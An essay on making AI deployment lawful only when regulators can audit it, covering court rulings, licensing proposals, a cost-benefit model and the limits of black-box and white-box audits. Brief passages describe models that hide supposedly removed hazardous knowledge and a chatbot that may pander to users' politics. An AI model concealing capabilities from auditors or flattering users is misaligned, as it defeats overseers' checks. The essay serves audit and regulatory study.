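# Making the Legality of AI Deployment Depend on Whether Regulators Can Audit the System

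## What the rule would require and where the idea comes from

A capacity condition is a legal rule that allows an AI system to be deployed only if the responsible regulator is able to audit it. Under ordinary product law, a product's legality depends on whether it is safe and whether its maker has filed the right papers. A capacity condition makes legality depend on the state as well, because the product can't be used while the regulator lacks the people, tools, legal powers or time to examine it. Courts, parliamentary committees and researchers have proposed parts of this idea since at least 2009.

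Suppose a hospital wants a model to decide which emergency patients a doctor sees first. The vendor trained the model, a large neural network, on millions of past admissions. In the vendor's tests, it missed fewer heart attacks than triage nurses did, but neither the vendor nor the hospital can explain why it puts one patient ahead of another. The health regulator has the authority to inspect the model, but its staff of lawyers, nurses and a few statisticians have never examined such a system, and the regulator owns no computers that could run one.

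If the law requires no approval, the hospital switches the model on, and the regulator hears about it when something goes wrong. If the law does require approval, an official may well read the vendor's own test report, find nothing wrong and sign. Under a capacity condition, the hospital has to wait until the regulator can audit the model, even if nobody has found a fault in it and the vendor neither caused the regulator's weakness nor can fix it. The system's legal status before the regulator decides is called the default rule, and most of the dispute over capacity conditions is about that default. Someone is worse off because of the regulator's ignorance, whether patients sorted by an unexamined model or patients whom a good model would have helped.

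### The terms

An audit, or inspection, is a structured examination of a system, its documents and its maker against stated criteria. Someone other than the maker must conduct it, so the maker's own tests do not count, however thorough. Audit capacity is whatever a regulator needs to complete a competent audit: staff, tools, computing power, legal powers and time. A system is auditable if a competent outsider can check the claims people make about it. An audit requires both capacity and auditability. A regulator may lack the staff to audit a triage model with complete logs, and even a well-staffed regulator may be unable to audit a system whose maker kept no records.

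A model is opaque if nobody can trace its outputs to reasons a person can follow, even with access to its code and parameters (the numbers, often billions of them, that training has set). Opacity differs from secrecy in that it remains even after a court orders the code and parameters disclosed.

Ex ante control means checks before a product may be used, as with a new drug. Ex post control means enforcement once it is in use, as when an inspector visits a restaurant that has been open for years. A high-risk system is one whose use can seriously harm people's health, safety or rights, and the European Union's AI Act lists such uses and attaches special duties to them. The label depends on the use, not the software, so a model that sorts emergency patients is high-risk while the same model drafting the hospital's newsletter is not. Frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or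 near the highest capability available, fit this scheme badly because they have no single use, so it is often unclear which regulator is responsible.

### Three versions of the rule

People who want legality to depend on inspection can mean quite different things by it.

In the design version, the maker must build a system that can be inspected. Shen, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Regulatable AI Systems*, argue that a requirement protects nobody if compliance can't be checked, so if society wants to regulate AI systems, developers must design them to be regulatable. They went through two checklists for governments that buy AI, one from the Canadian government and one from the World Economic Forum, and asked whether an expert could verify that a system met each technical item. They found that some items can be checked. For example, once an agency has chosen a metric, software can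 monitor it and flag unusual values. But they judged the accurate evaluation of large language models to be an unsolved problem. An example of a design duty is the Forum's item that has the supplier keep a log from modelling and training through testing to implementation, so that somebody can later reconstruct what happened. Our hospital's vendor would have to supply such a log, and could then deploy the system even if nobody ever read it.

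In the audit version, each system needs a completed audit before use. The licensing scheme of the legal scholars Gianclaudio Malgieri and Frank Pasquale belongs to this family. A more mechanical example comes from Saparning (2026), in *AI Deployment Authorisation*, who proposes to score every deployment from 0 to 100 on risk (R), alignment with human goals and professional norms (A), effects on third parties (E), human control (C) and auditability (T). The system may operate only if

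min(R, A, E, C, T) ≥ τ

where τ is the threshold for that jurisdiction and field. Taking the minimum means that strength in one respect cannot buy off weakness in another, so an accurate model with poor logs stays out. Where human safety is at stake, the lower end of each score's confidence interval must also clear the threshold, which makes uncertainty count against the applicant. And if any of the required evidence is missing, the deployment gets a refusal or goes to a human reviewer before any scoring begins.

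Saparning defines risk as the probability and severity of harm, so under the formula a more dangerous system would score higher and pass more easily. The scales for risk and third-party effects must be reversed to fix this. A larger gap is that the scheme does not score the assessor. An authority with no capable staff could issue valid certificates based on documents it does not understand.

The readiness version closes that gap by keeping a whole class of systems unlawful until the regulator has shown that it can audit that class. For instance, a legislature might bar hospitals from using any opaque triage model until the health regulator has found a stated share of the defects that testers planted in sample systems. The share found would be an estimate of the regulator's detection rate, the probability that an audit finds a serious defect that is present. But this is also the strictest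 version, because nothing the vendor does can satisfy it, so an excellent triage model waits as long as a dreadful one. A legislature can easily combine it with the other versions by requiring, once the regulator has passed its test, either an audit of each system or only a design that permits one.

### Early statements of the idea

The oldest statement of the idea concerns machines with no AI in them. In Germany's 2005 federal election, about two million people were eligible to vote on computers made by the Dutch company Nedap. The voter pressed keys, a memory module stored the vote, and the same machine calculated the totals at the end of the day. Two complainants challenged this. In its *Judgment of the Second Senate of 3 March 2009*, the Bundesverfassungsgericht, Germany's constitutional court, held that citizens must be able to check the essential steps of voting and counting reliably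 and without expert knowledge. The Nedap machines failed this test because neither voters nor polling officials could tell whether the module had stored the vote as cast, and reading the module again would only show what the machine had recorded.

The Physikalisch-Technische Bundesanstalt, a federal technical institute, had inspected sample machines, and the interior ministry had approved both the type and its use in the election, though it refused to release the test reports because of Nedap's company secrets. The Bundesverfassungsgericht ruled that these official checks could not make up for what citizens were unable to check themselves. It held that even publishing the source code would have added little, since only specialists could evaluate it. The court's main reason was specific to elections, since in a republic watching over the vote is the citizens' own task. But it also made an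 argument about scale that applies to other software. A single faulty or manipulated program affects every device that runs it, whereas tampering with paper ballots takes great effort and carries a high risk of discovery.

The court declared the ordinance on voting machines and the use of these particular machines unconstitutional, but it let the election stand because nothing indicated that the machines had miscounted or that anyone had manipulated them. It also left room for electronic voting. A machine would be constitutional if it also printed a paper record that the voter checks and officials keep. This is the design version of the rule, with the citizen as inspector. The judges dismissed the argument that machines give faster results, because the constitution does not require a result soon after the polls close and officials had usually delivered preliminary results within hours anyway.

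An earlier episode in the same story is closer to a rule that depends on what the regulator can do. When Nedap applied for approval in 1997, officials lacked the legal power, rather than the expertise, to examine and approve a computer-controlled machine under the ordinance then in force. The government amended the ordinance to suit the machine in April 1999, and the machines were first used in that year's European election, according to the Bundeswahlleiterin, Germany's federal election authority.

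Eight years after the ruling, *AI Now 2017 Report* (Campolo, Sanfilippo and colleagues, 2017), written for a research institute at New York University, extended the demand from elections to everyday government. It recommended that core public agencies, such as those in criminal justice, healthcare, welfare and education, stop using "black box" systems. At a minimum, such systems should be open to public auditing, testing and review. The public, in practice researchers and other outsiders, would do the inspecting, and an agency that cannot open its system to them should stop using it.

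In that recommendation, Campolo and colleagues use "black box" to cover pre-trained models that nobody has reviewed or validated, systems licensed from vendors, and software that agencies wrote themselves. Much of this opacity comes from secrecy or neglect, which an agency could fix with a better contract and proper testing. Kate Crawford, a co-founder of the institute, made a similar point in the AI Now Institute's *AI experts want to end black box algorithms in government*, saying that it can be possible to disclose how a system performs without disclosing its code. A truly opaque model is a harder case, since neither kind of disclosure would make its reasons clear. The argument also rests on due process, which protects people when the state makes decisions about them, so it applies more readily to a public hospital than to a private lender. The institute addressed officials' competence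 in a follow-up the next year. Route Fifty's *AI Experts Want Government Algorithms to Be Studied Like Environmental Hazards* (2018) reports that it urged governments to build their own expertise and called for audits by outside researchers. This advice on good administration fell far short of a ban on systems that the available experts cannot audit.

The discussion widened to include private firms in April 2018, when a House of Lords committee published *AI in the UK*. The committee thought it unacceptable to deploy any system with a substantial impact on a person's life unless the system could generate a full and satisfactory explanation of its decisions. It recognised that deep neural networks often could not do so, and accepted that this would delay their deployment for particular uses until somebody found an alternative. Our hospital would again have to wait, but hiring better inspectors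 would not help, because the system itself would have to generate the explanation.

This is an odd form of inspection, because the explanation comes from the system being inspected and, however fluent, may not match how the system reached its decision. The report gives regulators a smaller role, recommending that they be able to require more transparent forms of AI in safety-critical fields, "even at the potential expense of power and accuracy". The government was unpersuaded. According to *To Lead in AI, House of Lords Urges UK to stay nimble*, a commentary by the Canadian law firm McCarthy Tétrault, ministers replied that too much emphasis on transparency might deter the development of deep learning, and that broad transparency requirements in healthcare had to be weighed against the likely benefits. The delay might also be long. Six years later, the House of Commons Science, Innovation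 and Technology Committee acknowledged in *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024) that the reasoning of some AI may be "strictly unknowable". If so, the Lords' test would permanently ban those systems from every use that significantly affects anyone.

A similar demand acquired legal force in France. On 12 June 2018 the Conseil constitutionnel, the court that reviews French statutes before they take effect, ruled on a data protection law that let public agencies make decisions about individuals by algorithm alone. The challengers objected that a self-learning algorithm can revise the rules it applies, so an agency that used one would be handing its rule-making power to software, and nobody could publish the rules in advance. The court upheld the law, citing the strict limits the law placed on such decisions.

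The agency must state that it used an algorithm and, on request, disclose the algorithm's main characteristics. If it cannot do that without revealing a protected secret, it may not decide by algorithm alone. (Nedap's company secrets, by contrast, had kept the German test reports from the public without preventing the machines' use.) The person concerned can appeal to the administration, which may not decide the appeal by algorithm alone, and a judge can later demand the algorithm's characteristics. The algorithm may not use sensitive data, such as data on health or political opinions. The agency must also have enough command of the algorithm and its changes to explain to the person, in detail and intelligibly, how the algorithm handled the case. That last duty comes from *Amendement N° CL237* (Forteza, 2018), proposed by the bill's rapporteur in the National Assembly. The court concluded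 from this duty that an algorithm able to revise its own rules without the agency's control and validation cannot be the sole basis of a decision.

The French test applies to the official who runs the system. An official who cannot follow the algorithm may not let it decide alone but may still consult it. That leaves considerable latitude, and French courts and scholars are still asking how much a person must contribute before a decision counts as only partly automated. The conclusion about self-revising algorithms also does not cover an opaque neural network whose parameters stay fixed after training, so whether such a network may decide alone depends on how much detail the duty to explain demands. The test does not require a regulator to examine the system first. Elsewhere in the same decision, on the handling of data about criminal convictions, the court held that respect for private life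 did not oblige the legislature to require prior authorisation.

In October 2019, Germany's Data Ethics Commission, an expert body set up by the federal government, proposed prior authorisation for some algorithmic systems. It sorted systems into five levels by their potential for harm. Those at the lowest level need no special measures. Systems with some potential for harm face transparency duties and ex post control, and those with regular or significant potential for harm may also need prior approval. For systems with serious potential for harm, the commission envisaged continuous oversight through a live interface to the supervisor. Systems at the highest level face a complete or partial ban. At the middle levels, the inspector is clearly the regulator, and a system that needs approval cannot be used without it. The commission also wanted a national centre of competence to give supervisory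 authorities technical expertise, but it did not make any system's legality depend on whether that centre was operating.

Few of these texts make a system's legality depend on the regulator's own competence. An approval scheme like the commission's works only if the official who approves a system can tell a sound one from a defective one, and writers usually take that ability for granted. Shen and colleagues at least say openly that their analysis assumes there are enough qualified AI and domain experts to review each system, but the health regulator in the hospital case has none.

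## The arguments for and against making inspection a condition of legality

Even if its regulator cannot inspect triage models, a legislature must decide whether hospitals may use them. Either decision leaves somebody worse off, so the dispute is about who should bear the consequences when a regulator cannot inspect.

### The case for

In *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence*, Malgieri and Pasquale (2023) propose a presumption that high-risk AI is unlawful. Before selling a system, its maker would have to overturn that presumption by showing a public authority that the system is secure, non-discriminatory, accurate, appropriate to its purpose and correctable.

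They call this showing a justification and distinguish it from an explanation. An explanation is an account of why a system produced a result, while a justification is proof that the system meets a named standard. The vendor of the triage model might not know why it ranked one patient above another but could still prove that it misses no more heart attacks in women than in men. Transparency is one of the standards, so the vendor would also owe some explanation, but the scheme does not depend on it.

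The presumption has a basis in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, which makes whoever processes personal data responsible for proving that the processing complies. Malgieri and Pasquale read this as a rebuttable presumption that automated decisions are illegal. That is a bold reading because, as they acknowledge, the GDPR generally lets a company start processing without anybody's permission. Their main addition is to require the proof before the system goes on sale.

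The main reason for putting the burden on the maker is that the maker has the information, including what data went into the model and which tests went badly. It also often has far more money than the authority supervising it. The maker can keep its information advantage even when it is audited. HireVue, which sells AI hiring software, advertised that its product had passed a civil rights audit. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues write in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* that the company appears to have severely limited the audit's scope, and that it let people read the result only after they signed a non-disclosure agreement. Pymetrics, a competitor, framed the questions its auditors asked.

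Supporters also say that a legal duty has no force if nobody can check compliance. Shen and colleagues made this point about the design of systems, and Malgieri and Pasquale make it about institutions, calling legal values "mere dead letters" unless some body exists to put them into practice. Suppose the law forbids triage models that discriminate against disabled patients, but no official can tell whether a model does. A vendor that pays for testing then has higher costs than one that doesn't, and can be undercut on price because it obeyed the law. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, makes a similar argument about the government's own decisions, which outsiders cannot meaningfully review, contest or sanction if they cannot understand them. This is only an analogy, since Caputo is writing about the AI that agencies use, which he proposes to audit better, and not about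 private products.

We should not take the slogan too literally. Some breaches that no official could have found in advance become obvious later, when patients die and lawyers ask for the records. The prospect of a lawsuit therefore gives the vendor a reason to comply. The slogan is much closer to the truth for harms that nobody notices. For example, no single patient will know that a model makes people from their neighbourhood wait eleven minutes longer on average.

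Blocking an AI system after people have come to rely on it can hurt them. In early 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked Replika, a companion chatbot, and then ChatGPT. Malgieri and Pasquale think the orders were warranted, but note that many users had come to depend on these systems and suffered real distress. By then, the authority could only choose between the harm of leaving the systems running and the harm of cutting users off. A hospital could face a similar problem if it reassigned its triage nurses and learned two years later that it had to switch the model off. Malgieri and Pasquale therefore want regulators to check systems before deployment, starting with the most troubling practices of the largest companies and perhaps with systems that affect more than a million people.

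However, they do not propose a capacity condition. They concede that the bodies likely to judge these justifications would need investment and new powers, but they would use existing institutions in the meantime and let them adapt. Until it has adapted, an authority that cannot evaluate a proof must either approve some applicants without being able to check their proofs or refuse them all, which is what a capacity condition explicitly requires.

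Making legality depend on the regulator's capacity to audit may have a useful effect on lobbying. Where unexamined systems are lawful, a vendor gains from a weak regulator. Under a capacity condition, the vendor loses sales while the regulator stays weak, so it has reason to want the regulator properly funded, but also to want an easy test of whether the regulator is ready.

### The case against

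In *The Open-Box Fallacy*, Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026) argue against the view that nobody should deploy AI in a sensitive field until people can explain its internals. They agree that looking inside a model is useful and can reveal faults that ordinary tests miss, but they consider it a fallacy to treat such insight as the decisive condition for deployment.

They compare AI with surgery. Hospitals and licensing boards don't need a theory of a surgeon's cognition before letting her operate, because they rely on examinations, supervised practice, records of outcomes, malpractice liability and the power to take away her licence. Understanding what happens inside a system also doesn't guarantee control over it. Konrad and colleagues cite a clinical experiment that found a gap of 53 percentage points between detecting information about a hazard inside a model and seeing it reflected in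 the model's output. An inspector could have found the right information in the model and still been wrong about what output a doctor would receive.

They also argue that AI performs unevenly across tasks that look alike. In a field experiment with consultants, AI improved the work on many tasks, but on one complex managerial problem the consultants who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to reach a correct solution. Regulators should therefore grant permission for particular uses, and they could not tell which uses to permit from a general understanding of the model.

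In place of explanation they propose six checks. The permission must cover a defined use. Somebody independent must be able to check the outputs. Somebody must monitor the system after release, and a named party must answer for it. People affected by a decision must be able to get reasons and appeal, and the authorities must have settled beforehand what would make them withdraw permission. Each check scores 1 if it is present and documented and 0 if not, and the deployment's overall score is the lowest of the six:

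VC_min = min(v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅, v₆)

As with Saparning's minimum, a single zero blocks the deployment, and six ones only allow the authorities to consider it.

These arguments are about making explanation a condition of legality, which is a narrower requirement than audit. Konrad and colleagues call auditing necessary but incomplete. They object that New York City's law on hiring software requires a bias audit but gives rejected applicants no meaningful appeal and does not suspend a tool after a bad result. They also accept that a system should not make consequential decisions on its own if nobody has a plausible way to check its outputs, although it may still advise a named person who is responsible. That is close to a capacity condition, with the main difference that the competent checker need not be the regulator.

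The rule proposed by Konrad and colleagues may even be the stricter of the two. They rate five fields as high, medium or low on each of six checks, and every field has at least one low. Medicine and credit are weak on monitoring, hiring on withdrawal of permission, and autonomous vehicles on appeals by the people affected, while criminal justice is weak on four of the six. The ratings are illustrative and describe the surrounding rules, so a conscientious deployer could add the checks its field lacks, but few seem to do so. Of 692 AI medical devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had approved, only 62, or 9.0 percent, had documents that included a prospective study for surveillance after release. Konrad and colleagues say this gap would block authorisation under their standard.

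The philosopher Alex John London made an older form of the objection in 2019, arguing that doctors have always relied on treatments they cannot explain. They prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still don't know why lithium stabilises mood. Explanations have also misled them. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy on the theory that removing as much tissue as possible would keep breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed that the theory was false. London concludes that tested accuracy matters more than explanation, and that insisting on a simpler, less accurate model can lead to avoidable deaths.

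Several philosophers have replied on behalf of the patient. Chan (2023), in *Black-box assisted medical decisions*, argues that doctors who cannot explain a decision give less respectful care, even when the decision is reliable. Chan would reserve opaque models for patients in desperate situations and for cases where the doctor can confirm the answer independently. *"Just" accuracy?* (2022) grants London's point about uncertainty in medicine but holds that fairness demands an explanation when a hospital allocates scarce resources, as in triage. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) raises a similar worry about ending treatment, since families often dispute whether doctors are stopping because treatment is futile or because it is being rationed. It allows, however, that greater accuracy might compensate for the lack of explanation. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical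 AI* argues that explanations, even approximate ones, can also make doctors and models more accurate together.

London's argument does little to weaken the case for a capacity condition. Researchers could test lithium properly without understanding how it worked, because they could give it to some patients and compare them with others. Judging a system by its accuracy still requires someone competent to measure the right thing. London discusses a neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia and rated asthmatic patients as being at lower risk than average. Asthmatic patients in the hospital records had died less often because doctors had sent them straight to intensive care. A triage model that learned the same pattern would look accurate on past data but would give asthmatic patients low priority.

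Guha and colleagues object on more practical grounds that governments may be unable to run such a regime. They found no agency in the United States in 2023 with the position or resources to audit AI. They also doubt that anyone can write a good standard for a general-purpose model, because it has no single task. Car crash tests, by comparison, work because engineers know what crashes are like. Developers update their systems constantly, so the regulator must decide which updates need a new licence, and a hospital could wait months for a fix to a known fault. The number of systems will probably grow as small models catch up with large ones, and some developers will evade the rules from abroad. Large companies can bear the costs more easily than small ones, and licensing becomes a partial ban if the requirements are too onerous.

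A supporter of the capacity condition can accept most of this, since the rule is meant for regulators that cannot do the job. But if standards take years to write and the systems keep changing, the regulator may never be ready, and a temporary ban becomes a permanent one. Guha and colleagues would rather start with compulsory incident reporting and with private auditors under public oversight. Collecting incident reports takes far less expertise, but they cover only failures that somebody notices and traces to the system.

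Another objection, on principle, is that a firm's rights should not depend on a regulator's budget. A vendor can fix its model but cannot hire engineers for the regulator. Two identical models could be lawful in one country and unlawful in another because one health ministry pays better salaries, and a government could ban a technology without a vote by leaving posts unfilled. Budgets also change for unrelated reasons. Caputo describes the US federal government cutting its expert workforce while its agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI, 445 of them "high-impact".

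Malgieri and Pasquale would answer that deploying high-risk AI is a privilege for which a firm must apply. They expect American companies to invoke free speech, as the facial recognition firm Clearview AI did against an Illinois privacy law, and they note that the court in that case applied only intermediate scrutiny. They compare licensing to the permits that cities require for parades. That comparison gives less support to a condition that depends on regulators' capacity to audit. A city may require a permit, but it would have trouble defending itself if it refused every parade for lack of staff to review applications.

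A better answer is that somebody's rights depend on the regulator's budget whether unexamined systems are lawful or unlawful by default. If they are lawful, the same staff cuts reduce patients' protection, and nobody votes on that either. The complaint therefore doesn't show that the firm should win, but it does give the firm a fair claim to a deadline for the audit or to some way of paying for it.

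### Working out the decision

Much of this disagreement is about quantities: how many systems are defective, how much harm they do, and how much an inspection costs and finds. A simple model shows how these fit together. Let p be the share of systems that are defective and H the harm that a defective one does. A sound system is worth V over its lifetime and brings a benefit of B each month. An inspection takes T months. It finds a defect with probability d, the detection rate, and wrongly rejects a sound system with probability f. The expected value of each choice, per system, is then:

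- Permit now: (1 − p)V − pH
- Inspect first: (1 − p)(1 − f)(V − BT) − p(1 − d)H
- Forbid: 0

Requiring inspection loses some of the value of sound AI systems, because some are deployed late or never, but it also removes a share d of the expected harm.

The figures in this example are invented. Five percent of systems are defective (p = 0.05). A sound system is worth 60 in total and 2 a month, so a four-month inspection reduces its value to 52. The inspector detects 60 percent of defective systems and wrongly rejects 5 percent of sound ones. For a fairly harmful defect (H = 400), permitting yields 0.95 × 60 − 0.05 × 400 = 37, and inspecting yields 0.95 × 0.95 × 52 − 0.05 × 0.4 × 400, or about 38.9. The table adds a weaker inspector and a more harmful defect.

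| Harm of a defective system | Permit now | Inspect, d = 0.6 | Inspect, d = 0.3 | Forbid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H = 400 | 37 | 38.9 | 32.9 | 0 |
| H = 1,500 | −18 | 16.9 | −5.6 | 0 |

In the first row, a capable regulator should inspect, though the gain is small, and an incapable one should allow the system without inspecting it. Inspection causes losses of about 10.1 through delay and wrongful rejections. It prevents expected harm of pdH, which is 12 for the capable regulator and 6 for the incapable one. The losses equal the prevented harm at a detection rate of about 0.5.

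In the second row, the incapable regulator should forbid deployment. Inspecting systems would be better than allowing them without inspection, but the defective systems it missed would do more harm than the sound ones would do good. Inspection is better than a ban only when the detection rate exceeds about 0.37.

So a capacity condition always requires a weak regulator to forbid, even though it should sometimes permit. The condition is sound only where the expected harm without inspection exceeds the expected benefit (pH > (1 − p)V). With these figures, H must be above 1,140. In the first row, the condition would lose an expected value of 37 for every system it kept out.

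The label "high-risk" mostly tracks H, so it does not settle which row a system belongs in. A triage model, for example, can do great harm and also save many lives. The row also depends on p, which a regulator can hardly know if it has never examined such a system. When H is 400, permitting beats forbidding as long as fewer than 13 percent of systems are defective. When H is 1,500, the limit is just under 4 percent. A burden of proof on the maker would help most here, since the maker is best placed to produce evidence about defects.

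The required detection rate also rises with the size of the harm. For a harm of 3,000, an inspection must find about 69 percent of defects before it is better than a ban, and for a harm of 10,000, about 91 percent. If the harm is below about 200, even a perfect inspection is not worth a four-month wait. A legislature therefore cannot certify a regulator as capable in general, because the same staff may be good enough for only some classes of systems.

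Waiting for a regulator to improve also loses about 1.8 in benefit per system for each further month of delay. Suppose the weak inspector in the first row could reach a detection rate of 0.6 by hiring. Holding systems back in the meantime would be worthwhile only if the hiring took about a month or less. Whether real inspections cause delays of this size, and what detection rate real auditors achieve, are empirical questions.

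Guha and colleagues cite discouraging research on health inspectors, who disagreed 60 percent of the time on whether to cite a major violation when they saw identical conditions. If the health code has a right answer, one inspector in each disagreeing pair was wrong, so the average error rate was at least 30 percent. That rate may not apply to software audits, but errors on that scale would matter. If f were 0.3, inspecting with a detection rate of 0.6 would yield only 26.6 in the first row, well below permitting, and 4.6 in the second. The same research found that training and peer review made inspectors more accurate and consistent.

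### What the model leaves out

The model treats harm as a fixed sum, but people learn from using a system and can stop. If monitoring exposes a defect after a third of the damage, a harm of 1,500 falls to 500. Permitting the system then yields 32 instead of −18, which is better than either a ban or the weak inspector. A ban also produces no data on how the system performs with real patients. This is a serious argument for permitting deployment, but it assumes that someone is monitoring the system and that the hospital can withdraw it without much harm. The 9 percent figure for medical devices casts doubt on the first assumption, and the Italian cases on the second.

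Adding up benefits and harms also hides who receives them. An expected value of 37 might combine slightly shorter waits for most patients with much worse care for a few. Malgieri and Pasquale note researchers' concern that the data behind melanoma detectors do not adequately represent patients of all racial backgrounds. A regulator can run the calculation separately for each group, and a model that passes overall may fail for one of them. This requires more data and skill, which makes it difficult for a regulator short of both.

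Finally, some people reject weighing harms against benefits. Malgieri and Pasquale hold that certain wrongs are too serious for compensation after the fact, and Germany's constitutional court did not ask whether the Nedap voting machines counted more accurately than people do. On this view, a hospital wrongs patients if it ranks them with a system nobody can explain, even if they get better care on average. A right not to be treated this way supports a demand for reasons more directly than it supports making legality depend on the regulator's capacity to audit. Patients would still have that right after the regulator had hired the engineers it needed, and an audit that found no defect would not tell them why they had to wait.

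## What an inspection of an opaque model can establish

The value of an inspection depends on how likely it is to find defects, which depends on what the developer lets the auditor see. An auditor who can only feed patient records to our hospital's triage model will find different faults from one who can examine the model's internals, read the vendor's test reports and question its engineers. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) points out that people who call for audits often don't specify which kind of access they mean. As far as the public knew in January 2024, outside auditors of the leading models had worked with black-box access and a few summary documents.

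Auditors can check a model without understanding it, as *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) notes in separating auditability from explainability. Which claims they can check depends on the access they have.

### Testing from the outside

With black-box access, the auditor sends patient records to the triage model and sees the priority it assigns to each. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, compare this to crash-testing a car without inspecting its parts. They consider it the minimum for a meaningful audit because it yields evidence about the model that people will use. Black-box access also exposes few trade secrets, and the auditor can reuse the test when the vendor changes the model's design.

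Cen and Alur treat an audit as a hypothesis test, in which the auditor starts with a presumption about the system and gives it up only if the evidence against it is strong. If the system is presumed to comply with the law, somebody has to prove a violation, and the vendor gains by handing over as little data as possible. If it is presumed not to comply, the vendor has to prove that it does, as under Malgieri and Pasquale's licensing scheme.

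New York City's rules on hiring software require enough data for a "statistically significant" bias audit but don't specify whether the auditor should presume that the tool is fair or that it is biased. The choice matters because a statistical test can reject a presumption but cannot confirm it. If the auditor presumes that a tool is fair, and it is, collecting more data will not produce the significant result that the rules seem to require.

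Suppose the health regulator presumes that the triage model fails at least one patient in 1,000, where a failure means giving the lowest priority to someone whose life is in danger. The auditor draws n patient records at random, and the model handles all of them correctly. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 95 percent confidence, the auditor can rule out any failure rate that would make a clean run less than 5 percent likely. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

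p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 3,000 clean tests, the failure rate is therefore below about 1 in 1,000, and the regulator can drop its presumption. After ten clean tests, it could still be as high as 26 percent. Had the regulator presumed compliance instead, ten clean tests would have left the vendor just as safe as 3,000.

A limit of 1 in 1,000 may not be very reassuring. An emergency department that sees 80,000 patients a year could have 80 failures a year and still be within it. To lower the limit to 1 in 100,000, the auditor needs 300,000 tests without a failure, and someone has to know the right answer to each one.

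The test will also reject some good systems. A model that fails one patient in 10,000 is ten times better than the regulator requires, but it has a 26 percent chance of failing at least once in 3,000 tests. If the auditor instead runs about 4,750 tests and allows one failure, the regulator gets the same assurance, and the chance of rejecting that model falls to 8 percent.

The auditor must fix these numbers beforehand and limit how often the vendor can try again. A model that fails exactly one patient in 1,000 has a 5 percent chance of passing the original test. If the vendor can submit it up to 14 times, with fresh records each time, it has about a 51 percent chance of passing at least once. Cen and Alur warn that the usual statistical guarantees no longer hold when auditors repeat their tests or reuse the same data.

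The most important limit is that the result holds only for inputs like those tested. If 2 percent of the hospital's patients are pregnant, about 60 of the 3,000 records will be theirs, and 60 tests without a failure can show only that the failure rate for pregnant patients is below about 5 percent. If the model always fails on a condition that one patient in 10,000 has, there is a 74 percent chance that no such patient is among the 3,000 and the auditor sees nothing wrong.

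With language models, it is harder to say which inputs are alike. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested whether 17 text models would disclose that they were AI systems. When users asked directly, disclosure rates ranged from 8 to 92 percent across models. But the wording of the question explained 26 to 37 percent of the variation in responses, while the choice of model explained only 10 to 18 percent. An auditor who asked every question in the same style could get a favorable result that would not hold for users who phrase their questions differently.

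Casper and colleagues make the stronger, general claim that, without further assumptions, no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black-box system. Outside testing alone can therefore reveal faults but cannot rule them out. In the triage example, the further assumption was that future patients will resemble the sample.

### Access to the internals

An auditor with white-box access can read the model's parameters, record its activations (the numbers that pass through the network as it processes an input) and train a copy of it further. One advantage is that the auditor can search for failures much more effectively, using the parameters to calculate how each small change to an input would affect the output and repeatedly changing the input in whichever direction makes the model do worse. This search for the worst case can find a failure that random testing, which estimates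 how often the model fails on ordinary patients, would almost never reach, though the auditor still has to judge whether a real patient would ever produce such an input.

When a developer says it has removed an ability from a model, an auditor can train a copy further to check whether the ability is gone or only dormant. The model's answers alone may not show the difference. Casper and colleagues note that harmful abilities can come back after a little additional training. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested methods for making models forget hazardous knowledge and found that most of them appeared to hide the knowledge instead.

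Access to the internals can even provide some evidence that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues describe a chatbot that may pander to its users' politics. Without internal access, an auditor can only collect conversations in which it didn't pander. With access to the activations, the auditor can train a simple program to predict from them whether the user is conservative or liberal. If the program fails, the activations probably don't contain that information, and without it the chatbot can't tailor its answers to the user's politics. This evidence is limited because a better program might have found the information. An auditor could use the same method to look for traces of a patient's race in the triage model.

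Developers worry that their parameters will leak. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors could run their analyses remotely on the developer's servers, or work on the developer's premises, as the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors do at nuclear facilities. They think such arrangements could reduce the risk to about the level companies already accept from their ordinary practices.

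Cen and Alur believe that auditors often don't need access to the whole training process. New York's law, for instance, concerns the rates at which a hiring tool selects different groups, and an auditor can estimate those from outputs. They are right about standards like this one, where the law regulates outcomes and a violation shows up in ordinary cases. The case for more access is much stronger when a fault is rare, dormant or deliberately hidden.

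### Records and people

Casper and colleagues use the term "outside-the-box access" for access to the training data, code, documentation and results of the developer's own tests. An auditor can't determine from these records how the model behaves. Cen and Alur explain that developers can train very different models on the same data, because the result also depends on the design, the settings and the random numbers from which training starts. The records are most useful for helping an auditor decide where to look.

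Inspection sometimes reveals a problem that no test would. Around 2017, Facebook's formula for ranking posts gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes. The company's data scientists later found that posts drawing the angry emoji were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation and low-quality news. Facebook did not detect the problem until 2019, according to Cen and Alur, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021. Without running the system, an auditor who had read the formula in 2017 could have asked the company to justify that weight.

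Records matter just as much for the triage model. If it had learned the misleading pattern about asthmatic patients, testing it on more records from the same hospitals would not expose the mistake, but an auditor who asked how the hospitals had treated those patients might notice it.

Auditors can often learn such things fastest by asking somebody. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo thinks that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, and that auditors primarily need access to people. An engineer can tell the auditor which results worried the team, what the team tried and abandoned, and which documents to read.

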